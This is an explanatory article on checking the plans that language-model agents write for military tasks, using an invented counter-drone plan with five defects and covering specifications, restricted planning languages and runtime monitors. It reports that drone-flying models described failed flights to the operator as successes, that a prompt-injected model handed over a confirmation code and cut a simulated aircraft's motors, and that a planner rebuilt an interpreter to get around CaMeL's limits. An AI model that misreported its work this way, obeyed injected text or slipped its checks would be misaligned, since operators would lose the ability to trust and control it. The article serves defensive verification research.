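# Checking the programs that AI agents write for each military task before they run

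## Agents that write a new program for each request

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out requests by calling tools. A tool is a function that reads from the world or acts on it, such as a radar feed, a database, a network control, or a weapon. Many agents pick one tool call at a time. Others write a short program for the whole request, which an ordinary interpreter then runs. The program is the agent's plan, and the language model that writes it is the planner.

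Since the whole plan exists before any tool runs, a separate program, the checker, can read it first and accept or reject it. The checker compares the plan with a specification, a formal statement that the plan must satisfy, such as "No interceptor leaves without a human release" expressed in logic. Most of the techniques were developed to verify ordinary software, before language models existed. Engineers used to apply them once per program, before it went into service, and had weeks to do it. A planner writes a new program for each request while somebody waits for the result.

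### One action at a time, or the whole plan first

*AgentArmor* (2025), a paper on defending agents against attack, breaks the standard agent's loop into steps. The model receives its instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. It may first reason in writing. It then calls one tool with particular parameters, the tool runs, and the output is added to the text that the model reads before choosing the next call. The remaining actions are never written down in advance. Anyone who can get text into a tool's output can try to steer the next call, an attack called prompt injection.

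In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) had language models fly drones in this way, mostly in simulation, through a server with 98 tools. A model has no clock and can let time pass only by making another call. When asked to hold position for about ten seconds, the models came within two seconds of that in 26 of 110 trials. They reported 62 of the 124 failed flights to the operator as successes. The server could also take a whole flight plan in a single call and supervise the flight itself. A script with no model used this method to fly a 37.8-minute mission, which continued through a four-minute loss of connection.

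*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) calls writing down every step before running any "plan-then-execute". In its example, a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to his boss. The model commits to two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an email, before it sees the calendar. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third call, but it can still change what the boss reads, because text from the calendar goes into the body of the email.

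*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence against prompt injection, and uses plans written in a restricted form of Python. The planner writes the plan from the trusted request. When the plan needs information from untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model, a second language model without tools, which reads the text and returns only a value. One sample plan reads the messages in a channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's email address from them, and sends a message to that address.

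A drawback of planning first is that the planner must foresee what the tools may return and write a branch for each case. If a tool returns something that no branch covers, the agent has to stop and write another plan.

### Why tests of earlier plans do not cover the next one

Teams can trust conventional software because they test a program and then run that same program many times, so every test bears on every later run. A program that an agent writes for one request may run only once. The next request yields a different program, and the same request may also yield a different one on another day, because a model's output is not deterministic, as Ramos Silva and Burke note.

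A record of good plans is therefore evidence about the planner's defect rate, but it is weak evidence about the plan now waiting to run. If 1,000 plans in a row have no defects, the true defect rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). That limit applies to future plans only if the new requests resemble the earlier ones and the planner stays the same, so it no longer holds after a new kind of attack or a software update.

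An analysis of a plan's text can cover every path and every input, whereas a test follows one path with one set of inputs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions. A plan with branches and loops represents a set of such sequences, one for each combination of sensor readings and human answers it might receive. The checker has to establish that every sequence satisfies the specification. This is easier because plans are short and the planning language can be deliberately restricted. The Python subset in CaMeLoT excludes arbitrary "while" loops, and its checker needs to recognise only four kinds of program region: tool calls, assignments, conditionals and loops.

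### Language models in military staff work and targeting

Thunderforge, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, uses agents built on language models for campaign development, drafting courses of action, wargaming and allocating resources. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* that the project began with two combatant commands. Scale AI, the vendor, cites results from the project at the Pacific and European commands in a sponsored page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. The 36 percent figure in the title is advertising and comes with no description of how it was measured.

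More is public about the Maven Smart System, the targeting and intelligence platform that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives the fullest account of what language models do inside it. Users can question assistants that have access to their organisation's tools and data, analyse documents they upload, and, without writing code themselves, build functions that call a language model. Until 2026 the model was Claude, from the company Anthropic. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran.

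The Pentagon has since replaced Claude in Maven, after refusing Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was saying all the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier, and was comparing users' impressions of ChatGPT and Grok. For testing, the speed of the change matters more than the dispute behind it. Any confidence users had built up in the old model did not transfer to the new ones. The Pentagon's AI strategy also requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, and Kane and Chaudhry conclude that "test now, deploy forever" no longer fits systems that change so often.

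Public sources describe no fielded military system that verifies each plan before it runs, and they do not show whether the agents in Maven write complete plans or choose one call at a time. The Pentagon's newer Agent Network scans intelligence and operational systems and offers commanders options within seconds. The Department of War states in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the network does not itself select or strike targets. The department promises rigorous testing and oversight during development and fielding, but it does not mention checking individual plans. A defence official outside the programme told Defense One that keeping track of every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026).

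This silence is weak evidence, because a classified system might well check its plans without anyone outside knowing. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts have been urging the Pentagon to publish more about its AI office since the office changed its name. Still, the open research literature supports the same conclusion. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for an agent's whole task. CaMeLoT, which does check whole plans in advance, appeared some months after they closed their main search in May 2026. Two of its authors work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, but its evaluation rests on a general benchmark for agents and on the work of computer security teams.

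### The counter-drone plan and five defects

A small invented plan makes the techniques comparable. An operator tells the agent to deal with radar track T17: if it is a drone inside the northern zone, ask the duty officer for a release, send one interceptor, and log the outcome either way. The planner writes this:

```
 1  track   = read_radar("T17")
 2  report  = read_report("T17")
 3  kind    = classify(report)        # quarantined model
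 4  outcome = "nothing sent"
 5  if kind == "drone" and inside(track.position, NORTH_ZONE):
 6      release = request_release(track)     # duty officer answers
 7      if release == "granted":
 8          send_interceptor(track.position, 1)
 9          outcome = "one interceptor sent"
10  log("T17", outcome)
```

The radar counts as a trusted source, but the text report does not, because it may come from a tired observer, a member of the public or the enemy. The quarantined model reads the report and can return only "drone", "aircraft" or "unclear". The plan can end in three ways: the test in line 5 fails, the officer withholds the release, or an interceptor flies.

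Four of the five defects change the code a little. The fifth leaves it alone.

1. The planner adds a shortcut for close targets. If `track.distance < 500`, the plan calls `send_interceptor` at once, and it requests a release only on the other branch. Every test with a distant drone passes.
2. Line 8 becomes `send_interceptor(position_from(report), 1)`, with the quarantined model reading coordinates out of the report. Whoever wrote the report now aims the interceptor.
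3. Line 8 moves inside a loop, `for p in track.last_positions`, and launches at each `p`. The officer released one interceptor, and the plan sends as many as the radar has stored positions.
4. Line 5 tests `SOUTH_ZONE`. The release, the source of the position and the number of interceptors are all in order, but the plan guards the wrong place.
5. The program is exactly as printed, and T17 is a light civil aircraft. The report calls it a drone, the quarantined model returns "drone", and the officer, who has the same report to go on, grants the release.

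A civilian example from Nikolaou and colleagues closely resembles Defect 1. One of their policies is that no agent may isolate a computer from its network without approval from the incident response team. They consider a request that mentions confirming the alert and isolating the machine but omits the approval.

### Safety, liveness and information flow

A safety property states that something bad never happens. A violation occurs at a definite moment, and nothing that follows can repair it. For the counter-drone plan, one safety property is that no interceptor launches before the officer has granted a release for that track, and another is that one release never leads to more than one launch. Defect 1 violates the first and defect 3 the second. Defect 4 also violates a safety property, but only if someone has written one that names the northern zone. A checker with rules only about releases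 and numbers would accept the defect.

A liveness property states that something required eventually happens. Here, the requirement is that every execution logs its outcome. Line 10 is outside both conditionals, so every path reaches it if every tool call returns. If `request_release` can wait forever for an officer to respond, the program may never write the log entry, so the checker needs a guarantee that the call times out. A liveness policy in CaMeLoT requires an agent handling a security alert to resolve or escalate its incident ticket before it finishes. Rules that apply to one call at a time, as CaMeL's do, cannot naturally express this requirement, because the violation is a missing call.

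Information flow concerns which data can influence which outputs or actions, and it is defined by comparing two executions. For example, two executions can have the same radar data and the same answer from the officer, but different text in the report. In the correct plan, whenever both executions launch, both interceptors go to the same position, so the report does not influence the position. Under defect 2, the two positions can differ.

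Influence also passes through branches. Line 5 tests `kind`, which came from the report, so even in the correct plan the report affects whether anything launches, as the operator wanted. A specification that barred the report from influencing the launch in any way would reject the correct plan, while one that protects only the position accepts it and still catches defect 2. Whoever writes the specification has to know which of the two influences is legitimate.

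Many checkers track information flow with taint, a mark showing that a value came from an untrusted source. The mark spreads to whatever the program computes from that value. In CaMeLoT, a result takes the mark of its least trusted input, and one policy forbids a money transfer if either the recipient or the amount is tainted. The policy would cover defect 2 if it checked a position instead of the recipient.

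### Soundness and false alarms

Let E(P) be the set of all executions that a plan P can have, and let φ be a safety or liveness specification. The plan satisfies φ if every execution in E(P) does. An information-flow specification must instead hold for every pair of executions in E(P). A checker is sound if, given its assumptions, it never accepts a plan that can violate φ. A false alarm occurs when the checker rejects a plan that satisfies φ.

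A checker can be sound simply by rejecting every plan. Reducing false alarms without losing soundness is difficult because a checker usually analyzes a simplified version of the plan. Nikolaou and colleagues simplify a loop by assuming that it may either repeat or end after each round. The simplified plan then includes every execution of the real plan and some extra ones, so the checker misses no violations in the loop but may report one that occurs only in the extra executions. For example, if the list `last_positions` in the loop of defect 3 always holds exactly one entry for this radar, the plan launches once and obeys the rule. A checker without information about the list's length still has to reject the plan. The planner must then rewrite it or a person must take over, while the drone keeps flying.

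The checker's guarantee assumes that the interpreter runs the plan as the checker modelled it, the tools behave as described, and φ expresses what the commander meant. The guarantee does not rule out Defect 5. A sound checker correctly accepts that plan because the program does exactly what φ demands.

### Other places to put a check

Sandboxes, simulations and runtime monitors also stand between a planner and an accident, and each does a different job from a check before execution.

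A sandbox runs a program for real but lets it reach only what is inside the sandbox. This limits damage but does not check whether the plan is sound, and it suits code that processes files better than code that launches something. A simulation runs the plan against a model of the world. It can reveal behaviour that no specification anticipated, but each run shows only one execution. For example, a run in which the simulated T17 never comes within 500 metres will not reveal defect 1.

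A runtime monitor checks each action just before it happens. The one in Ramos Silva and Burke's server tests every command against altitude and speed limits and a geofence, a boundary that the aircraft may not cross. In 110 trials designed to provoke a crossing, the models declined in 48, the server blocked the other 62, and no aircraft left its zone. A weaker safeguard in the same server asked the model itself to confirm dangerous commands with a one-time code. A model under prompt injection returned the code and cut the simulated aircraft's motors.

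A monitor that checks each call separately misses violations that arise only from a combination of calls. Kekatos and colleagues describe an evacuation agent that requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo manifest so that its free text mentions ammunition, and sends the aircraft over. Each call is admissible on its own, but together they misuse the medical emblem. Their monitor keeps the history and tries each call on a copy of its world model before allowing it. In simulation, a planner that had no information about the rules reached a forbidden state in most missions without the monitor and in none with it. About four in five of the episodes with a refusal still reached an acceptable outcome. The agents in these experiments represent likely roles and are not fielded systems.

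Even a good monitor can act only once the program is running. With defect 1, it would block the launch when the drone is already within 500 metres, whereas a check in advance would have sent the plan back to the planner before the first radar reading. A monitor that can only block actions also cannot add a missing one, such as the log entry. But it can check the actual values, which are not available before the program runs. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore use both methods, checking the order of calls and the origin of data before execution and leaving rules about concrete values to CaMeL at run time. In the counter-drone plan, T17 may leave the northern zone between line 1 and the officer's answer, and only a new reading at the moment of launch can show whether it has.

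## Turning orders and rules into statements a machine can check

The requirements on a plan come from standing policy, tool contracts and the individual order. Staff write standing policy, such as "No interceptor launches without a release", before any plan exists and can take weeks over it. A tool contract states what must hold before a call to a particular tool (the precondition) and what the tool then guarantees (the postcondition). For `send_interceptor`, the precondition might be that there is a release for that track and enough interceptors are in stock, and the postcondition might be that the stock has fallen by the number launched. The order supplies the rest, for example track T17, the northern zone and one interceptor. Its formal version must be ready within seconds of the operator's request.

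Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, prefer rules that cover everything an agent does to rules for a single task. Someone has to write task-specific rules for each new request. Few users can do this in formal notation, and if a model does it, the check again depends on an unreliable model. An agent under orders still needs task-specific rules, because a checker can catch defect 4, the wrong zone, only with a requirement drawn from the order.

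### Thirty rules for a checkpoint

Few examples of military rules for AI agents are public. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) simulates a checkpoint with four gates, where a language model directs drones, ground vehicles and robots. The paper lists all 30 rules used in the simulation: ten rules of engagement, ten on workflow and ten on what each kind of asset may do.

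Some of these become formulas once somebody has listed which tools count as force, containment or de-escalation. Rule ROE-03 requires an attempt at de-escalation before containment or force:

```
AG( (call_contain or call_use_force) -> deescalation_called )
```

AG means "at every step of every possible execution", and `deescalation_called` becomes true once the plan has called a de-escalation tool. The rule that only ground robots may issue verbal warnings is simpler to check, since the checker only has to look at the device specified in each warning call. The rule that a report must follow every resolved incident is a liveness property, `AG( call_resolve_incident -> AF call_report )`, where AF means "eventually, on every execution".

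Other rules depend on facts that change during the mission. At least one asset must stay at each gate at all times, and assets with low batteries must return or be replaced. These rules can also be written as formulas, but a checker can verify them in advance only if it has a model of where every asset starts and how it moves. A runtime monitor has to track the battery levels.

The other rules depend on a judgement. ROE-01 forbids lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, but no sensor returns "hostile intent" as a value. ROE-08 limits the agent to observation if it suspects that noncombatants are present. The 30 rules divide roughly as follows.

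| What the rule depends on | Rules of engagement | Workflow | Asset limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order or arguments of tool calls | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Facts that change during the mission | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| A judgement | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Precedence between rules | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Some placements are debatable. The inspection workflow, for example, is a plain sequence of steps until the last one, which requires a confirmed threat. But the judgements are concentrated in the rules about force. The one rule about precedence, ROE-05, bars operators from overriding the safety rules. A checker enforces it by testing every plan against standing policy, whatever the operator ordered.

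A rule that requires judgement can still become a formula if a tool call supplies the judgement. In the counter-drone plan, the officer makes the judgement through `request_release`, and the checker verifies that no launch precedes the officer's answer, though it cannot verify that the answer was right. The formula must also specify which answer is required, not just that the plan asked. In the security-centre example of Nikolaou and colleagues, the rule on human approval is satisfied as soon as the plan has called `request_ir_approval`. Their safe plan makes that call and isolates the computer on the next line without testing the reply. Unless the tool itself halts the plan after a refusal, the formula permits isolation against the team's decision. For the interceptor, the condition must therefore be "release granted", and the checker has to track the branch in line 7.

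Solanki and colleagues add rules to the model's prompt as text instead of turning them into formulas. Their software picks the three rules whose wording best matches the command. The same model, under a different prompt, then judges the resulting plan. One test command sends all assets to the east gate, which leaves the other gates empty. A plan that obeyed this command failed under strict scoring, but the judging model could still pass it if the overall monitoring goal seemed to be met. A formula for gate coverage would produce the same result for the same plan every time.

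### How much of a policy becomes logic

Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents. Forty-nine have no stated requirements, and 19 include only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the key word. Seven contain rules precise enough to verify. They used two of these seven, one for customer service and one for voice assistants in cars, and added a medical-records assistant, whose rules they generated with language models and an automated hazard analysis.

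They then found that ordinary program code could enforce 42 of the 51 rules in customer service, 17 of 18 in the car and 34 of 57 in the medical case, or 74 percent overall. Simple checks were enough for 95 percent of these 93 enforceable rules, and the other five needed temporal logic or information-flow tracking.

The 74 percent is a share of civilian rules that were already fairly precise. It also includes checks that code makes during the call, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. A checker that has only the plan could settle fewer rules. Of the 30 checkpoint rules, 17 can become formulas, and 11 of those require only the plan and a list of tools. One set of rules is weak evidence for a military figure, but a lower share is plausible because rules of engagement depend on intent, which is harder to put into a formula than the dates and amounts in refund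 rules.

The rules that code could not enforce concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. Code can enforce some of them if they are reworded. For example, an airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, but what counts as asking is open to interpretation. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Similarly, the checkpoint rule could replace "standoff distance" with a fixed number of metres. Code could then check the rule, but the rule would be cruder, since a distance that suits a truck may not suit a person on foot.

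When the agents had only written instructions in the prompt, they broke enforceable rules in 20 to 78 percent of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Translating policy text automatically

Organisations have many written policies but few people who can translate them into logic. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes an Amazon service that uses language models to translate policy documents into rules for an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true together. Experts can then inspect the rules in structured English, run test cases and correct errors. Afterwards the service checks chatbot answers against the rules. Three models translate each answer into logic, and in the strictest setting the service approves the answer only if all three translations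 agree and the answer follows from the rules.

The service wrongly approved ten answers in 1,689 decisions about public policy documents, using rules that nobody had corrected. An and colleagues report this as 99.4 percent "soundness", meaning the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. In the usual sense, a sound checker makes no wrong approvals as long as its assumptions hold. The service also approved only 14.9 percent of the valid answers. With a single translation, it approved 28 percent of them but wrongly approved 27 answers. Each check took 5 to 15 seconds on average.

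These error rates do not carry over directly to plans. A plan is already code, so the checker can read it without a language model, and only the policy needs translating. The most useful evidence on translating policies is a small case study of an airline's refund rules. Several person-hours of human correction removed the two wrong approvals among 62 decisions and raised the share of valid answers approved from 25 to 45.5 percent. Much of the work was settling what the policy meant. For instance, passengers could be eligible for a refund after a five-hour delay, but it was unclear whether those who travelled anyway could claim it.

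The translation repeatedly mishandled exceptions. The airline's document first denies refunds to anyone who missed a flight that operated, but later grants refunds to passengers who were denied boarding. The translation treated both rules as absolute, and the solver exposed the contradiction when a question involved both.

The checkpoint rules may conflict in a similar way that a solver could miss. One rule requires an asset at every gate at all times, but another forbids redeploying all assets "unless a confirmed threat requires it", which suggests that some gates may go without an asset if the threat is serious enough. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a model encodes requirements for a solver, which tests whether each rule's condition can occur, whether each rule can be broken and whether all the rules can hold together. The two checkpoint rules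 would pass, because a plan that always keeps an asset at every gate satisfies both. Only the commander can say whether the exception was meant to override the rule that every gate must have an asset.

### Drawing requirements from the request

There is time to make such corrections to standing policy, but not to an order. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore tested whether a model can automatically extract requirements from a request. Their model fills in one of ten fixed forms, called typed obligations, such as "every execution eventually calls a", "b only after a" or "no side effects except these". Ordinary code rejects any obligation that names an unknown tool and turns the rest into formulas for the model checker, so the model never writes logic itself.

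The choice of form matters even when two forms sound the same in English. If a is a release request and b is a launch, "No launch before a release request" could become "b only after a" or "b is forbidden until a occurs". In the logic used here, the "until" form also requires that a eventually occur. The correct counter-drone plan would fail that requirement, because it never requests a release when T17 turns out not to be a drone.

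The test used 97 civilian tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle email, banking, travel and workplace chat. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified exactly the required set of state-changing tools on 85 of them. Three more counted as faithful because the request made an action conditional. The model scored lowest on banking tasks, at 75 percent. The checker may accept an incomplete plan if the model misses a required action, or reject a good plan if the model adds an action that isn't required.

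For comparison, four models wrote the formulas directly. Nikolaou and colleagues called a task clean if every formula was well formed and used only names that exist. Of 97 tasks, 12 were clean with GPT-4.1 nano, 79 with GPT-4.1 mini, 94 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 96 with Claude Haiku 4.5. With the typed forms, all 97 were clean. The forms prevent few malformed formulas with the better models, but a person still has only ten patterns to review, and the output stays valid with a weaker model. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) also translates through an intermediate form, whose structure carries over into the logic by construction.

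A well-formed formula may still express the wrong requirement. In one banking task, the user wants the password changed if recent transactions look suspicious. The extracted formula requires only that a password change remain possible after the plan has fetched the transactions. A plan that always changes the password satisfies this formula, and so does one that changes it only when nothing looks suspicious.

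In a separate test of 20 prepared cases, the extracted formulas blocked every faulty plan and passed every correct one. The researchers wrote both plans for each case by hand to match the ten forms, so the result shows that the forms work when the extraction is right, but not how often real orders fit them.

### Defect 4: the wrong zone

The counter-drone plan still passes all the standing rules with `SOUTH_ZONE` in line 5. It also satisfies the tool contracts, because `SOUTH_ZONE` is a valid zone and the call to `inside` is correct.

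Suppose T17 is a drone in the northern zone. The test in line 5 fails, so the plan never requests a release from the officer. The plan logs "nothing sent" and ends normally, and the drone keeps flying.

The extraction test would not have penalised this mistake, because the score covers which tools a request requires and not the values passed to them. The missing requirement has to name the zone:

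```
AG( call_send_interceptor -> inside(track.position, NORTH_ZONE) )
```

With it, a checker that keeps the branch conditions finds the fault. In any execution that reaches line 8, the drone's position is inside the southern zone. If the zones do not overlap, every launch violates the formula, and the checker can return an example with a drone in the south, a granted release and an interceptor in the air. CaMeLoT drops branch conditions and does not model values, so it could not prove that even the correct plan satisfies this formula.

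The formula covers only half of the order, since a plan that never launches anything also satisfies it. The other half is that the plan must request a release in every execution where T17 is a drone in the northern zone.

If the planner misreads the order and also writes the specification, both the plan and the specification can contain `SOUTH_ZONE` instead of `NORTH_ZONE`. The plan then passes the check even though it guards the wrong place.

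### A formal query that the user confirms

Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, argue that only the user can close the gap between a formal specification and the user's intent. A checker can test whether a program satisfies the specification, but not whether it does what the user wants, because that intent exists only in the user's mind. Even a good specification allows some programs the user would not want, because people omit details when they ask for something.

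The Astrogator system checks programs in Ansible, a language for configuring computers. It uses a formal query that reads almost like English, such as `install zsh; set default shell for user="dev" to zsh`. The user confirms the query, and the verifier compares the program with it. A hand-built knowledge base supplies technical details, such as the name of a software package on each operating system, so the user doesn't need to know them.

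Six language models wrote 1,260 programs for 21 tasks, and 334 of the programs were correct. Astrogator accepted 277 of the correct programs, or 83 percent, and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones, or 92 percent. A fifth of the programs it accepted were wrong, because most of the programs it checked were wrong. It accepted most of these wrong programs on the basis of extra assumptions, which it lists for the user to review. The evaluation skipped that review and counted any program that could satisfy the query as accepted.

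One task closely resembles defect 4. The request was to copy a file from one path to another, with both paths meant to be on the remote machine. All six models wrote programs that copied the file from the controlling computer instead. None of the 60 programs was correct, but Astrogator accepted 49 of them on the assumption that the file on the controlling computer had suitable contents. Without the user's review, the check missed that these programs copied from the wrong machine.

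For the counter-drone plan, a query might read "if T17 is a drone in the northern zone, request release; if granted, send one interceptor; log the outcome". An operator could read that in a few seconds and would have a fair chance of noticing if it said "southern" instead, but how good a chance is unknown. Councilman and colleagues wrote the queries themselves and did not test whether users notice a wrong one, let alone whether they do so just after confirming fifty correct ones.

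### Is a second model independent evidence?

If the operator has no time to confirm anything, another model could write the specification from the same order. *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) does this for farm robots. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4 writes the mission, and another writes a specification in temporal logic without seeing the mission. GPT-5, which is from a different company, reads sample sequences of actions that the specification would allow and decides whether they match the request. A model checker then checks the mission against the specification.

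If the planner and the specification writer interpret an order independently, a misreading gets through only when both make the same one. Suppose each confuses two zones in one order out of 200. If their errors are independent, both will make this mistake in one order out of 40,000. The farm experiments show that disagreement can be informative. One request, for "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", has several possible meanings. GPT-5 rejected the first specification for it, and the specification writer then corrected itself. Across 14 missions with five attempts each, 63 of the 70 attempts succeeded, and the system resolved 10 of the 16 conflicts it detected.

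The argument against relying on a second model is that models share training data and habits, and here they also read the same ambiguous sentence. If the second model repeats the planner's mistake half the time, the figure of one in 40,000 becomes one in 400. The copying task is direct evidence of shared habits, because models from six different developers all chose the same wrong machine. Zuzuárregui and Carpin also found that letting their two writers exchange almost any information introduced bias, so they limited the exchange to the number of tasks in the mission. Even so, both writers are the same model. The judge in the checkpoint simulation is even less independent, because it is the planner's own model and reads the planner's answer.

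Checking a translation by reversing it can also miss errors. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, then test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. This can reveal an unstable translation. But if the first step turns "northern" into `SOUTH_ZONE`, the English version will read "southern" and the second translation will produce `SOUTH_ZONE` again, so the two formal versions will agree even though both are wrong.

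Even two independent readers would reproduce a mistake in the order itself. One farmer asked for a 300-foot row in a field that measured about 285 by 275 feet. The models had the dimensions, but the robot could not have planted the row without leaving the field. A standing rule about the field's boundary would have caught the mistake.

A second model's agreement is therefore useful, but it is weak evidence when the order is ambiguous, which is when the check matters most. Its disagreement is more useful, because the system can use it to choose which orders to send back to the operator. A command system could bypass language models altogether for the few values that decide where a weapon goes. If the operator selects the zone on a map, ordinary code can copy that choice into the formula, and the checker will reject defect 4 however the planner read the order. This works only for kinds of order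 that the form's designers foresaw.

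## Planning languages restricted so that plans can be checked

Given a specification, the checker has to decide whether the plan satisfies it. No checker can always do so for plans written in a general programming language such as Python. This follows from Rice's theorem. Rice (1953) proved, in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, that if some programs have a certain behaviour when they run and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour.

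A two-line plan shows why:

```
search()
send_interceptor(track.position, 1)
```

Here `search` can be any computation. If it finishes, the plan launches without a release, and if it runs forever, nothing launches. A checker that could always determine whether this plan can launch without a release could also determine whether `search` ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine whether a program finishes for every possible program.

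The theorem rules out only a checker that handles every program, always finishes, and never wrongly accepts or rejects one. A checker that sometimes rejects a good plan, or stops without an answer after two seconds, is still possible. The theorem does not cover questions about a plan's text, such as whether it contains the words `send_interceptor`. Designers can also choose a planning language that cannot express `search`.

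### What each restriction gains and costs

The most important restriction is on loops. If a plan may loop only over a finite list, and functions may not call themselves, every plan ends as long as its tools return. The planner cannot then write "read the radar until T17 enters the zone". It must instead take a fixed number of readings, for example sixty at one-second intervals, or call a `wait_until` tool with a time limit. Using the tool moves the open-ended loop into code that engineers can verify once.

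Banning `while` loops does not guarantee that a program will stop. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about medicines and rejects any program containing a `while` loop, a class, a `lambda` or a `global` statement. It does not ban ordinary function definitions, so a function that calls itself could still run forever, and a timeout has to stop it.

Arithmetic can make it impossible to build a checker that works for every plan, even if the plans have no loops. Suppose a plan launches if `p(x, y, z) == 0`, where `p` is a polynomial and the inputs are whole numbers of any size. Some input leads to a launch exactly when the equation has a whole-number solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can determine this for every polynomial equation. A language can avoid the problem by limiting the size of numbers or by leaving arithmetic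 to tools.

Reflection is a program's ability to inspect itself or to build and run new code. A plan that calls `exec(report)` runs whatever code the report contains, and a checker can't inspect that code before the plan runs. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) therefore disables `exec` and `eval`. The agent then has to stop and plan again if it discovers halfway through that it needs a different program.

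Computed tool names also make a plan hard to check, because in `call(name, track)` the variable `name` could stand for any tool. If the language requires every tool name to appear literally, a text search can find all the tools a plan could use, and a plan that doesn't contain `send_interceptor` cannot launch an interceptor. The drawback is that the planner must write a separate branch for each tool it might need.

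Planners seem to manage without most of these features. *Quasar* (2025) translates a subset of Python into a safer language and notes that many practical agent programs do not use classes or inheritance. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, argue that CaMeL's restricted Python keeps too many features, including exceptions and dynamic types, and propose a smaller language with bounded loops and no reflection. *Soteria* (2026) has the planner write short blocks joined by explicit jumps.

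But a planner can rebuild a missing feature from the remaining ones. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL without its policy checks on a banking task that involved following the instructions in a file. The planner wrote a small interpreter, with one instruction for each tool, so the file's contents could determine which actions ran. Two attacks succeeded this way. A checker therefore also has to track which data determines the branch a program takes.

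### STELP: a Python subset with checks at run time

*STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the American bank Capital One that runs code from language models without human review. The system parses the code, checks it against a configurable list of permitted constructs, and executes a translated version one statement at a time. The evaluated configuration permitted ordinary functions, loops and conditionals, 25 built-in functions and eight library modules. It barred `exec`, `eval` and `while True`, and stopped any loop after 100,000 rounds.

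The safety test used 164 harmless programs and 470 versions with a planted fault, such as an infinite loop or an attempt to open a system file. STELP blocked all 470 faulty programs and ran 98.1 percent of the harmless ones. CodeShield, a scanner from Meta that looks for known patterns, blocked 68 percent of the faulty programs and allowed 93 percent of the harmless ones. The comparison favours STELP because the researchers built its list of allowed constructs from those the harmless programs needed.

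STELP added a median of 0.19 milliseconds and a mean of 4.93 milliseconds compared with running the code directly in Python. The worst case was 520 milliseconds. When STELP blocks a program, a second model explains the problem to the model that wrote the program. In the test, this repaired 90.2 percent of programs in fewer than two retries.

STELP checks many things only as a plan executes, so it can block the plan too late. About 60 of the 470 blocks were for timeouts, exhausted stacks or ordinary run-time errors such as division by zero. In one example, a plan searches Wikipedia, writes to a database and then tries to open a network connection, which is forbidden. STELP stops the plan there, but the database has already changed. If the plan had launched an interceptor instead of writing to the database, stopping the plan would not bring the interceptor back.

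A list of permitted constructs also does not restrict the order of calls or where data comes from. All five defective versions of the counter-drone plan use only permitted constructs, so STELP would run them all. The loop in defect 3 would reach the limit only after 100,000 launches.

### SPA: six kinds of step

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, replace Python with a much smaller language, written in the data format JSON. The planner writes one complete plan per request, and if the checker rejects it, the request ends before any tool runs, with no second attempt. The language has six kinds of step:

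- `retrieve` loads a result that the agent stored during an earlier request.
- `tool` calls a tool. No other step can act on the outside world.
- `q-llm` asks the quarantined model for a value in a declared format.
- `display` shows something to the user.
- `condition` runs one of two branches.
- `loop` runs its steps once for each item in a list.

Plans cannot contain arithmetic or text templates, or define their own functions. Each condition is a single comparison, without "and" or "or". A plan cannot overwrite a variable, and variables created inside a branch or loop disappear when it ends.

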